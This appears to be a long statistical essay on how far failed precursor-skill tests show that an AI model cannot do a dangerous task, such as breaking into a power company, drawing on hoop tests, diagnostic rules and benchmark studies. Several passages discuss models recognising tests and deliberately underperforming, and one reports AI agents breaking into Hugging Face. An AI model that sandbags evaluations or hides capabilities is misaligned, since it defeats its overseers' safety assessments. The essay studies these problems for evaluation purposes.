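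*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar calculation to show how a naive safety case can go wrong. In its example, an AI system has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs, independently each time, so about a thousand clean tests in a row would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. But this assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If there were even a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned system would recognise every test and behave well throughout, the odds could never fall below 1 in 10.

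Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. An independent repetition starts again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If one tester uses the same instructions to present ten planted flaws of the same type in the same program, the test may be closer to one run than to ten, and the ratio may then be nearer to 0.39 than to the floor.

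Lucky passes change this analysis only slightly. If a model that can't find flaws sometimes guesses the right line, one pass no longer proves that it has the skill, and testers have to weigh passes against failures. Repeated failures with no passes still lower the estimate toward the same floor, as long as models without the skill fail more often than models with it.

### Misses that repetition does not remove

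Some misses recur on every run, but the formula treats all misses as random errors that a later run can correct. If the testers' software cuts off long files, a model will never find a flaw in the missing part, even if it has the skill to do so. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms will also fail every time. These models get the same results as models without the skill, so they raise the floor.

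Let u be the share of models with the skill that fail every run for a reason of this kind. The floor becomes [ε + (1 − ε)u] / [b + (1 − b)u]. If u is 10 per cent, an average of 2.9 capable models fail every run (the one real exception and 1.9 others), as do 65.6 incapable ones. The floor rises from 0.0625 to 0.18, and the lowest estimate that testing can reach rises from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. With these numbers, poor elicitation raises the floor more than the exceptions do.

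Deliberate underperformance could be worse, because it may be more common among the dangerous models. A model able to break into a company's network is presumably better than most at noticing when it is being tested. Suppose that 30 per cent of the capable models with the skill always hide it and none of the incapable ones do. The floor is then 0.42, and no amount of testing can bring the estimate below 9.5 per cent. If every capable model hid the skill, all 20 would fail, along with 64 of the 80 incapable ones, and a failure would raise the estimate from 20 to 24 per cent. Nobody has shown that current models behave like that, but a failed test is reassuring only to the extent that capable models would have passed it.

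Kaur gives a general reason why repeating tests can't solve this problem. If a model adopts a single policy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, everything testers observe depends on that policy, so all the results together can't provide more information about the model than the policy itself would. The estimate for an honest model has a floor for the same reason. Its test results are evidence about whether it can do the threat task only insofar as they show whether it has the precursor skill.

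The share of misses may change as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which evaluators repeatedly test an AI system as it grows more dangerous. In one scenario, the tests' detection rate drops to 10 per cent beyond a certain level of danger, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design new tests. From that level on, the evaluators' estimate falls further behind the system's real capability. A value of s measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

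### Hoop tests in political science

Political scientists have long used a similar argument to eliminate explanations of historical events. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, called it a hoop test, because a theory must pass through the hoop to remain viable. His example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Being out of the state proves him innocent, but being in it does little to prove his guilt.

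The example also has an exception, since a murderer can send poison by post. Van Evera recognised that failing an uncertain prediction damages a theory less than failing a certain one. He also graded predictions by uniqueness, meaning the extent to which other theories don't make the same prediction. For a precursor skill, the certainty of the prediction is 1 − ε and its uniqueness corresponds to b.

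Van Evera defined hoop tests as having high certainty and no uniqueness. The lack of uniqueness matters a great deal unless certainty is perfect, in which case ε is zero and any failure eliminates the theory. For example, if a prediction comes true in 95 per cent of cases when the theory is true and 90 per cent when it is false, the chance of failure is 0.05 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so a failure only halves the theory's odds.

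People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about what a failure means. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. No such plan appears in their diaries, letters or official papers. Some historians conclude that there was no conspiracy, while defenders of the theory reply that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera observes that the two sides disagree about how likely a real conspiracy would be to leave no written record, which is the equivalent of the exception rate for a precursor skill.

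Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, makes the same point with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone has shattered a horse trainer's skull. One suspect is a timid man. His timidity eliminates him if we assume that a timid man could never strike such a blow. If we assume only that he would be unlikely to, the clue is what Van Evera calls a "straw in the wind", and he remains a suspect. Collier has the investigator choose between these assumptions using background knowledge. That is reasonable, but two labels leave out everything between elimination and a slight doubt, where most precursor skills belong.

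Later work replaced the labels with probabilities. In the supplement to *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) treat the original hoop test as a clue that appears with probability 1 if the hypothesis is true, and then allow lower values. They warn against calling any failed hoop test devastating without considering the prior. Suppose a clue appears in 90 per cent of the cases where a hypothesis holds. If other evidence makes the hypothesis nearly certain, it will still hold in most cases where the clue is missing. With the ratio of 1/16 from the 100-model example, an evaluator who began 99 per cent sure that a model could break in would still be 86 per cent sure after learning that the model lacked the skill.

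Humphreys and Jacobs say that such a failure should reduce confidence only marginally. That is truer of the percentage than of the odds, which still fall by a factor of 16, and the chance that the model is harmless rises from 1 to 14 per cent. The fall in percentage points is largest when the prior odds equal 1 divided by the square root of the likelihood ratio. For a ratio of 1/16, those odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and the estimate drops to 20 per cent. *Integrated Inferences*, in its chapter *Bayesian Answers*, gives a similar case, with a drop from 0.74 to 0.26. If evaluators were already almost sure that a model was harmless, the estimate barely moves in percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

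### Ruling out a disease

Doctors have a rule of thumb for the same inference. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive. *SpPin and SnNout* (2014), a teaching page from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, gives the rule as "SnNout" (sensitive, negative, out), meaning that when sensitivity is high, a negative result rules the disease out. If the disease is the dangerous capability and a negative result is the missing skill, sensitivity is 1 − ε, and the rule amounts to saying that a small ε is enough to rule the capability out.

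*Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”* (Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2004) warns that a negative result on a highly sensitive test may not rule a disease out. Its clearest example is a set of clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease, which a medical website listed as able to rule the disease out because sensitivity was 93 per cent. But the specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, was only 23 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is the same ratio as ε/b. In this case it was 0.07/0.23, or about 0.3. People in the study with a negative result still had a 25 per cent chance of having Alzheimer's.

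The parallel extends to how people measure the rates. CEBM's example of a highly sensitive sign is the loss of the normal pulsation in the retinal veins, with a sensitivity of 100 per cent for high pressure inside the skull. Pewsner and colleagues trace the claim that a visible pulsation excludes high pressure to a study that compared patients known to have high pressure with people not suspected of having it. Such a study leaves out mild cases and people with similar complaints. This problem, which they call spectrum bias, can make both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are.

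AI evaluators risk the same bias when they include old or small models among the incapable ones. Suppose 60 of the 80 incapable models in the example are old, and all 60 lack the flaw-finding skill. Of the 20 recent incapable models, 4 lack it. All 20 capable models are recent, and one lacks it.

| Group | Prior | ε | b | ε/b | Estimate if the skill is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 models | 20% | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 | 1.5% |
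| The 40 recent models | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

The counts and the exception rate are the same as before. But an evaluator who knows that the model is recent should use the second row, where one of the five models that lack the skill can break in. The first row is right only for someone who doesn't know the model's age, which a developer always knows. *Integrated Inferences* warns that a prior and the strength of the evidence both come from the same beliefs about the world, so varying one while holding the other fixed can be a mistake. Here, moving to recent models both raised the prior and weakened the evidence.

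Estimates from small studies are also uncertain. Pewsner and colleagues examined the claim that a patient with no history of ankle swelling can't have ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. In the study behind the claim, patients without the swelling had about a 3 per cent chance of ascites, but only 15 patients had the condition, and the data were also compatible with a chance of 15.8 per cent. Pewsner and colleagues recommend publishing margins of error with likelihood ratios and the resulting probabilities. An exception rate for AI models should also have a margin of error, because few models are known to be capable of a dangerous task.

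### When the dangerous event is rare

A developer could avoid the exception rate by testing for the dangerous behaviour itself, but a capable model may produce it only rarely. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur analyses the null result, in which none of the testers' prompts produces harmful output. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, a null result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07.

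Kaur also compares a model that can produce a certain harmful output with one that can't produce it under any procedure, and states that a null result gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is". Taken literally, that is wrong. An incapable model always gives a null result. If a capable model produces the output with probability p on each prompt, independently, it gives a null result after n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so this is also the likelihood ratio. In Kaur's own table, this probability for an output that appears once in 1,000 prompts is 59 per cent after 520 prompts, 12 per cent after 2,100 and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. The ratio stays near 1 only while n × p, the expected number of harmful outputs from a capable model, is well below 1.

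The claim is nearly right for extremely rare outputs. If a capable model produces the output once in 100,000 prompts on average, a test of 2,100 prompts would still give a null result 98 per cent of the time. The claim is exactly right if the model can produce the output but never does so in response to the type of prompt the testers use. More prompts of the same type can't correct this systematic miss.

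Similar prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. To adjust for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. Kaur describes this as an approximation. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. For the output that appears once in 1,000 prompts, this would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 0.86.

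Testing for an easier precursor skill can be more informative than testing the dangerous task directly, because capable models demonstrate the easier skill far more often. In the next table, a model that can break into the power company succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000 against a realistic copy of the network, and an incapable model never does. The precursor test has the same rates as before.

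| Test | Attempts, all failed | Ratio | Estimate from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 100 | 0.90 | 18.4% |
| Breaking in | 1,000 | 0.37 | 8.4% |
| Breaking in | 5,000 | 0.0067 | 0.2% |
| Finding flaws | 1 | 0.39 | 8.9% |
| Finding flaws | 3 | 0.094 | 2.3% |
| Finding flaws | 10 | 0.0625 | 1.5% |

One failure to find a planted flaw lowers the estimate almost as much as 1,000 failed break-ins. A hundred failed break-ins lower it very little, because a capable model would probably have failed them all too. But the direct test has no floor at ε/b, and after about 2,800 failed attempts it lowers the estimate more than the precursor test ever can. A developer who can run thousands of realistic attempts, and has ruled out systematic misses, should prefer the direct test. Many developers can't run that many, and nobody should test a model by having it try to make a biological weapon.

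Kaur calls the property that makes the precursor test efficient "discrimination" and measures it in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is dangerous. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A failed campaign provides 3.17 bits, as much as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts when distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one half as high. In the 100-model example, 95 per cent of capable models and 20 per cent of incapable ones have the flaw-finding skill, so its absence provides exactly 4 bits. The advantage disappears if the skill is so easy that most harmless models have it too. Five failed campaigns that would each succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones together provide 2.92 bits, less than the single failed campaign in Kaur's illustration.

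In calculating figures for repeated campaigns, Kaur assumes that each gives a fresh chance to tell safe models from unsafe ones. If so, five discriminating campaigns provide 15.85 bits of evidence and divide the odds by about 59,000. Five tests of the same precursor skill can't accumulate evidence this way, because a capable model that lacks the skill will fail all five. With the rates in the example, they provide at most 4 bits.

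## How can the exception rate be estimated?

To estimate the exception rate ε, an evaluator has to find models that can do the threat task and count how many of them lack the precursor skill. This count excludes models that can't do the threat task, although the lack rate b depends on them.

### What to count

Developers usually have plenty of data on failures and very little on successes. Suppose a company has tested 40 models, and none could find the planted flaw or break in. The company can't estimate ε from these results, though it might cite them as 40 confirmations that a model without the skill is harmless. It has tested no capable models, so its estimate would be zero divided by zero. If the models were too weak to break in by any route, the results would be the same whether ε was 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

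Testing the 40 models measures how often similar models without the skill can break in. That rate changes as models improve, even if ε and b stay the same. If ε is 5 per cent and b is 80 per cent, a model without the skill has a 0.06 per cent chance of being able to break in when 1 in 100 comparable models can, and a 5.9 per cent chance when half can. Finding no exceptions among weak models is therefore poor evidence that a strong model without the skill can't break in.

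Testers can also miss exceptions because of how they choose which models to test. Realistic break-in exercises are expensive, so a developer may run them only on models that have already found planted flaws. Every capable model it discovers will then have the skill, and its estimate of ε will be zero whatever the true value. To avoid this, testers have to give the break-in exercise, or the closest safe equivalent, to some models that failed the precursor test.

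Testers also need to allow for the test's own errors. If the miss rate s is 30 per cent, about 6 of 20 capable models will fail a single run even if all 20 have the skill, and a careless evaluator would report an exception rate of 30 per cent. Let f be the share of capable models that fail all n runs. The estimate corrected for random misses is then:

**ε = (f − sⁿ) / (1 − sⁿ)**

After three runs sⁿ is only 2.7 per cent, so the correction is small. It does nothing about misses that recur on every run.

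### When no exceptions turn up

Suppose that 20 capable models all have the skill. The exception rate, ε, could be zero, but it could also be 5 per cent, with no exceptions among these 20 by luck. If ε were 13.9 per cent, the chance of finding no exception among 20 capable models would be 0.861²⁰, or 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make that chance smaller, so 13.9 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on ε. For n capable models without an exception, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The rule of three approximates this as 3/n, which gives 15 per cent here.

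Kaur calculates that it takes 299 trials without harm to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent, and traces the mathematics of zero counts to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For an exception rate, each trial is a separate model that can do the threat task.

| Capable models, all with the skill | 95% upper bound on ε | Rule of three | Mean estimate from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable | 33% |
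| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The last column starts from a uniform prior, which treats every exception rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before the count. After n successes without an exception, the average estimate of the rate is 1/(n + 2). The updating formula should use this average because it is the probability that the next capable model lacks the skill. Suppose there are 20 successes without an exception, b is 80 per cent, and the prior probability that the model can break in is 20 per cent. If the model then turns out to lack the skill, the estimate falls to 1.4 per cent. Using the upper bound instead gives 4.2 per cent, which suits someone who wants a plausible worst case.

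With so few cases, the average depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an evaluator initially gives strict necessity a 50 per cent chance and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over all possible rates. After the same 20 successes, the average exception rate is 0.2 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent. A developer who reports a very low rate should therefore also report the prior.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate, runs independent trials and checks whether the successes are few enough to conclude that the model's true success rate is below the threshold. They apply the method to published evaluations and find that several widely cited negative findings are based on too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside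 them.

The same test can be applied to a claim that a skill is near-necessary, by treating each capable model as a trial and counting the exceptions, which are capable models that lack the skill. To show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 5 per cent, an evaluator needs 59 capable models and no exceptions. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance that all 59 have the skill is only 55 per cent, so nearly half of such studies would fail to establish a true claim. Testing 93 capable models and allowing one exception gives the same confidence and raises the chance of establishing the claim to 76 per cent.

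Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential procedure, in which the evaluator checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. It needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This would suit estimating exception rates, since capable models appear a few at a time.

They add corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. The same problem arises when a developer checks ten candidate skills and chooses one that happens to have no exceptions. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5 per cent error by ten. This raises the upper bound on the exception rate after 20 successes with no exceptions from 13.9 to 23.3 per cent.

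### Models from the same family

All these bounds assume that the models are independent, but companies release several versions of the same base model. If one version can break in without being able to find flaws, the others probably can too, so testing five versions provides less information than testing five unrelated models.

Kaur's adjustment for related prompts gives a rough idea of how much less, with m now the number of models in a family and ρ the correlation between them. Suppose the 20 capable models belong to four families of five and the correlation is 0.5. The divisor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is then 3, so the 20 models count as about seven independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 13.9 to roughly 36 per cent.

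This is only an approximation, because the divisor describes the uncertainty of an average and may work less well for a count of zero. Another common approach gives each family its own exception rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, this gives a bound of about 29 per cent. If either all or none of the models in each family had the skill, the 20 models would count as four, and the bound would be 53 per cent.

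Evaluators will rarely know the correlation, and model families also resemble one another because companies train on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods. It therefore makes sense to report the bound for several correlations. An evaluator who can test one more model should also prefer one from a new family.

### "Almost necessary" conditions in social science

Social scientists study few conditions that are necessary without exception, so they have developed ways to measure how close a condition comes to being necessary. The sociologist Charles Ragin uses a measure called consistency, which for a necessary condition is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. This equals 1 − ε, so flaw-finding has a consistency of 95 per cent in the 100-model example.

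Ragin's measure also works with graded scores. The evaluator scores each model from 0 to 1 on both the threat task and the skill, takes the smaller of the two scores for each model, and divides the sum of these by the sum of the threat-task scores. Suppose one model scores 0.8 at breaking in and 0.6 at finding flaws, while another scores 0.4 and 0.9. The smaller scores add up to 1.0 and the break-in scores to 1.2, so the consistency is 83 per cent. A model whose skill score is slightly below its threat-task score counts as a slight exception, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a pass mark.

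The political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz test claims of necessity on cases in which the outcome occurred, and estimating ε requires the same kind of case. They also allow for measurement error. If evaluators wrongly record one model in 20 as lacking the skill, one apparent exception among 20 capable models is no reason to reject strict necessity.

Braumoeller and Goertz also address the objection that some necessary conditions are trivial. Gravity is necessary for war, but it explains nothing about why wars begin because it is also present in peacetime. A skill that 98 per cent of all models have can be just as trivial, since its consistency will be high even if it is unrelated to the threat task. Reporting b alongside ε shows when this is the case.

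Jan Dul, a management researcher, developed necessary condition analysis to find out how much of a condition is needed for a given level of an outcome. An evaluator using it would plot each model's flaw-finding score on the horizontal axis and its progress in breaking in on the vertical axis. If finding flaws is necessary for breaking in, no model with a low score gets far, so the top left corner of the plot is empty. Dul draws a line along the edge of the empty area and measures that area as a share of the space the scores could occupy.

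Such a plot might show that models with a flaw-finding score of 10 per cent can get past the power company's outer defences, but that no model scoring below 40 per cent has reached the control system. That would be more useful than a verdict of "necessary" or "not necessary", because a developer could use a model's low score to argue that the damage it can do is limited. But there may also be no such case because testers have tried few strong models, and the next one they try could reach the control system with a score below 40 per cent.

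### Whole problems solved without their parts

Researchers have counted exceptions on harmless tasks by testing whether AI systems that solve a whole problem can also do its parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, used HotpotQA, a collection of questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They split each of 1,000 questions into two parts, had people check the results, and gave the full questions and the parts to three leading systems of the time. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A person would first identify the film and then look up the year, but a system gave the right year and named the wrong film.

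When answers had to match the reference exactly, the three systems got at least one part wrong in 50 to 60 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly. Some of these failures came from overly strict grading, which could reject a correct film title because it lacked the word "film" in brackets. With more lenient grading, the figure fell to 38 to 49 per cent.

Tang and colleagues published every combination of right and wrong answers, so one can also calculate the lack rate. With lenient grading, the systems failed at least one part in 83 to 86 per cent of the questions they got wrong. For the system with the lowest exception rate, ε/b is 0.38/0.83, or about 0.47, so a failed part would only about halve the odds that this system could answer the whole question.

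The systems had often found a shortcut. Tang and colleagues noticed that the words of the second part tended to resemble those around the answer in the article, so a system could find "1999" near the band's name without identifying the film. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites an earlier finding that only 27 per cent of the HotpotQA questions studied required several steps. The people checking the 1,000 questions had removed those they thought needed only one step, but they could have missed shortcuts that a machine would use.

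*We-Math* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) builds this count into a test of mathematics problems with diagrams. Its "rote memorization" score is an exception rate, the share of the problems a model solves for which it fails a part. Because models' answers are unstable, the paper also reports a loose version that ignores one failed part in a two-part problem. One model, G-LLaVA-13B, still scored nearly 36 per cent on the loose version. However, the problems were multiple-choice, so a model could sometimes guess the answer to the whole problem.

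In a more recent paper, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tried to rule out the shortcuts. They gave models a question and the two documents needed to answer it, and discarded every question that the models could answer with a document missing. They then asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the whole question and each part. When everything was in English, the model failed at least one part in 12 per cent of the questions that it answered correctly. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, it failed the first part alone in 33 per cent of the questions that it answered correctly.

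The model may have had the skill in these exceptions. Meng and colleagues measured how much each document contributed to the correct answers and found that the one for the first part mattered even when the model had failed that part. Adding documents on similar topics also made the model much worse at these questions. The model seems to have used the information without being able to state it when asked. It still counts as an exception for an inability argument if the precursor test requires it to state the answer, because it fails the test but can do the whole task.

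### Missing skills and faulty tests

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 354 mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote a fixed list of steps for each problem, and a program checked the answers. Each model had eight tries at each whole problem and eight at each step on its own, and one correct answer was enough to count as a success. The main finding is that models often fail a problem even though they can do every step. Subtracting one set of published counts from another also gives the number of problems each model solved without help despite failing at least one step on all eight tries.

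| Model | Problems solved | With a failed step | ε | ε corrected for unstable results | b | ε/b (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 6 | 8% | 1% | 15% | 0.52 |
| The same model, trained on final answers | 106 | 18 | 17% | 11% | 16% | 1.05 |
| The same model, trained on steps as well | 96 | 8 | 8% | 4% | 12% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 20 | 12% | 9% | 15% | 0.86 |
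| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 14 | 27% | 22% | 24% | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 35 | 24% | 16% | 26% | 0.94 |

The correction relies on two runs of the single-step tests by Wang and colleagues, the second with more room for long answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed every step of 256 problems in the first run and 264 in the second. The verdict changed on 60 problems, so 34 failures must have become passes and 26 passes must have become failures. The extra room is unlikely to have caused the 26 new failures, which are about 10 per cent of the 256 problems, so most of them were probably bad luck. If the model fails a step by bad luck in 10 per cent of the problems whose steps it can do, the formula for random misses lowers its estimated exception rate from 24 to 16 per cent.

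The results for Qwen3-8B-Base provide a check on this method. Wang and colleagues selected the 354 problems partly because this model had solved every step of them in an earlier test. Unless the earlier grading was wrong, the model had therefore already solved every step of the six problems that appear to be exceptions, and its true exception rate on this set should be close to zero. The correction lowers the estimated rate to 1 per cent.

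Repeating the test would not remove some errors. Wang and colleagues compared the program's grades with an AI judge's on 997 answers, and found that the program rejected but the judge accepted 12.7 per cent of them. In a check of 34 disagreements, about two-thirds were due to the program's strictness or to faulty reference answers. If the reference answer for a step is wrong, a model that can do the step will fail it on all eight tries. A model may also get the right final answer once in eight tries without being able to solve the problem. Both errors inflate the exception rate, so even the corrected figures may be too high.

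Other exceptions are probably genuine, because each list of steps describes only one solution, and a model that solves the problem another way doesn't need those steps. However, the models' unaided solutions contained the answers to the listed steps about three to four times as often as they contained answers from unrelated problems.

For four of the six models, ε/b is between 0.86 and 1.13, or between 0.8 and 1.2 after correcting both rates for bad luck. On these problems, a failed step was almost no evidence that those models would fail the whole problem. Part of the reason is that Wang and colleagues chose problems whose steps an 8-billion-parameter model could do, which kept b low. A different set of problems might give a much lower ratio. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a step matters because it appears in the standard solution.

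Most published benchmarks don't allow such a calculation, because they report only separate totals for the whole tasks and their parts. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models 180 everyday problems that combine a common-sense choice with arithmetic. Llama-3.3-70B solved 73.3 per cent of the whole problems and both parts of 90 per cent. It therefore solved the whole but failed a part in at most 10 per cent of the problems, so its exception rate is between zero and 13.6 per cent (10/73.3). A weaker model, SimpleRL 8B, solved 25 per cent of the whole problems and both parts of 56.7 per cent, which is compatible with any exception rate from zero to 100 per cent. If benchmarks also reported how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred, readers could calculate the exact rate without further testing.

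The totals for people can't show that anyone solved a whole problem while unable to do one of its parts, because Alazraki and colleagues never gave the same person a whole problem and its parts. People solved 82.8 per cent of the whole problems but both parts of only 78.9 per cent. If each person had attempted both a problem and its parts, these totals would imply an exception rate of at least 4.7 per cent.

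Stronger models may have fewer exceptions. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) compared models' performance on hard and easier problems and found that stronger models were usually more consistent, although some powerful models did poorly. GPT-4 had the best consistency score, 92.2 per cent. However, in the results from Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy per attempt but also the second-highest exception rate.

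### From harmless tasks to the real threat

These experiments measure the share of problems that one model solves without a standard step, whereas ε is the share of models able to do one threat task that lack the precursor skill. The two rates can differ widely. If a model solves 10 per cent of its mathematics problems without some standard step, it doesn't follow that 10 per cent of the models able to break into the power company can't find flaws. That share may be large if the company runs software with a published flaw, and close to zero if it has repaired every published flaw.

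Testers can get a closer estimate by building a harmless task with the same structure as the threat, such as a replica of the company's network, and counting the models that break into it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model's score on some questions in a standard set predicts its score on the others, but that real tasks don't come from such a set. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example of how far a test can be from the real task. Testers can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they can instead check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

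A replica used to estimate the exception rate has to offer the same ways around the skill as the real target. If the testers write all the software themselves, it will have no published flaws, and a model that can't find new ones will be stuck. The exception rate measured there would be too low for a company with old commercial software. The estimate also has to hold for the next generation of models, which may be able to get around the skill in ways that current models can't, such as comparing a security update with the version it replaces.

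### Reference models as positive controls

An evaluator can give the precursor test to a reference model that can already do the threat task, or its closest safe equivalent. This model, which might be the developer's own strongest system or a competitor's, serves as a positive control, like a laboratory sample known to contain the substance being tested for. If it can break into the replica but fails to find the planted flaw, then either the precursor test has missed the skill or the model is a real exception. In both cases, a new model's failure on the precursor test is weaker evidence of inability than the developer hoped.

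A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists things that make a capability assessment valid, including appropriate controls and baselines and the same testing protocol for every model. For a precursor test, this means giving the reference model the same tools, time and prompts as the new one. If the testers spent months getting the reference model to find flaws but only an afternoon on the new model, the comparison would be misleading.

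One reference model that passes gives some reassurance that the test works but little information about ε, since the upper bound after a single success is 95 per cent. How testers obtain their reference models also matters. If they train models on recordings of people who find a flaw and then exploit it, ten such models would all pass, because the training taught them the skill. A better control is a model that learned to break in by whatever means worked. Even then, the estimate applies to a future model only if that model learned in a similar way, and developers change their training methods with every generation.

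### People and past incidents

Human experts are easier to find than capable models. An evaluator could recruit 60 professional penetration testers and test whether each can find a planted flaw, which could put a fairly tight bound on the exception rate for people. That bound would apply to models only if models acquire the skills in similar combinations. People often learn the basics first and in much the same order, while a model may do one part of a job very well and fail at a part that every trainee masters. The AgentCoMa results are also a reason not to apply the human rate directly to models, because people solved the combined problems about as often as they solved both parts, while models did much worse on the combined problems.

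Records of past attacks involve real threats, but they show what attackers did, not what they were unable to do. If 30 of 100 intruders got in through a published flaw, those break-ins did not require flaw-finding, but some of the 30 may have been able to find flaws and chosen the easier way. The share of attacks that bypassed the skill therefore shows that a workaround exists and how often people choose it, but it is not an exception rate. The three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment are a better case on this point, because the laboratory chose them for their lack of weapons experience.

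Incidents involving AI models are still few. CSIS reports that, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. These models seem to have been able to find flaws, so the break-in would add to the count of successes but not to the count of exceptions. But many agents took part, and the group's success doesn't show that each agent had the skill. Investigators could learn more by giving the models a standard flaw-finding test. Publicly known incidents are also a biased sample because they leave out attacks that went unnoticed, and the ways into a network change as companies repair old weaknesses.

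### Asking experts

When there are few capable models to count, the estimate has to come partly from experts' judgement. An expert who is asked "Is finding flaws necessary for breaking in?" will probably think of the usual method and say yes. A better question is "Of 100 models that can break into this company, how many would fail our flaw-finding test?" The evaluator should also ask what routes those models would take, so that other experts can add to the list and testers can try some of them.

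Experts can be badly wrong about such numbers. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters' estimates of the success rate of novices using language models were about five times too high. To guard against such errors, researchers can ask the same experts for exception rates on harmless tasks, measure the actual rates, and give less weight to the experts who do poorly. This assumes that people who are good at predicting how models solve mathematics problems are also good at predicting how they break into networks, which may not be true.

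An evaluator can combine an expert's estimate with counts by treating the estimate as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert estimates ε at 5 per cent and the evaluator gives this estimate the weight of 20 observations, one of them an exception. If testers then find that 20 independent capable models all have the skill, the total is one exception in 40, or 2.5 per cent. If the 20 models instead come from four families of related models and count as only about seven independent ones, the estimate is about 3.7 per cent. If one of 20 independent capable models lacks the skill, the total is two exceptions in 40, and the estimate stays at 5 per cent.

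The evaluator should also give less weight to old counts when a new generation of models arrives. If the 20 clean successes all came from last year's models, the evaluator might count them as ten, which gives an estimate of 3.3 per cent. There is no formula for the right discount, but a developer can check its choice by running the precursor test on each new model that succeeds at the safe version of the threat task, including those that nobody expected to succeed.

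## What do several failed precursor tests add up to?

Developers usually test more than one skill. To break into the power company, an attacker seems to need to find a flaw and then write exploit code, a program that uses the flaw to get in. A model that can do neither fails both tests. Repeating a test of one skill can't lower the odds by more than the ratio ε/b allows, but failing a test of a second skill can lower them further. How much further depends mainly on whether models that can do the dangerous task despite lacking one skill tend to lack the other too.

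### When to multiply the ratios

Suppose each of two skills has an exception rate of 5 per cent and a lack rate of 80 per cent, and the tests never miss a skill. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.0625. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.0039, so the failures together would divide the odds by 256 and lower a prior of 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models, 2,000 can break in, and 100 of those can't find flaws. If 5 per cent of those 100 also can't write exploit code, five models lack both skills but can still break in. Of the 8,000 models that can't break in, 6,400 can't find flaws. If 80 per cent of those 6,400 also can't write exploit code, 5,120 lack both skills. In total, 5,125 models lack both skills, and only five of them can break in.

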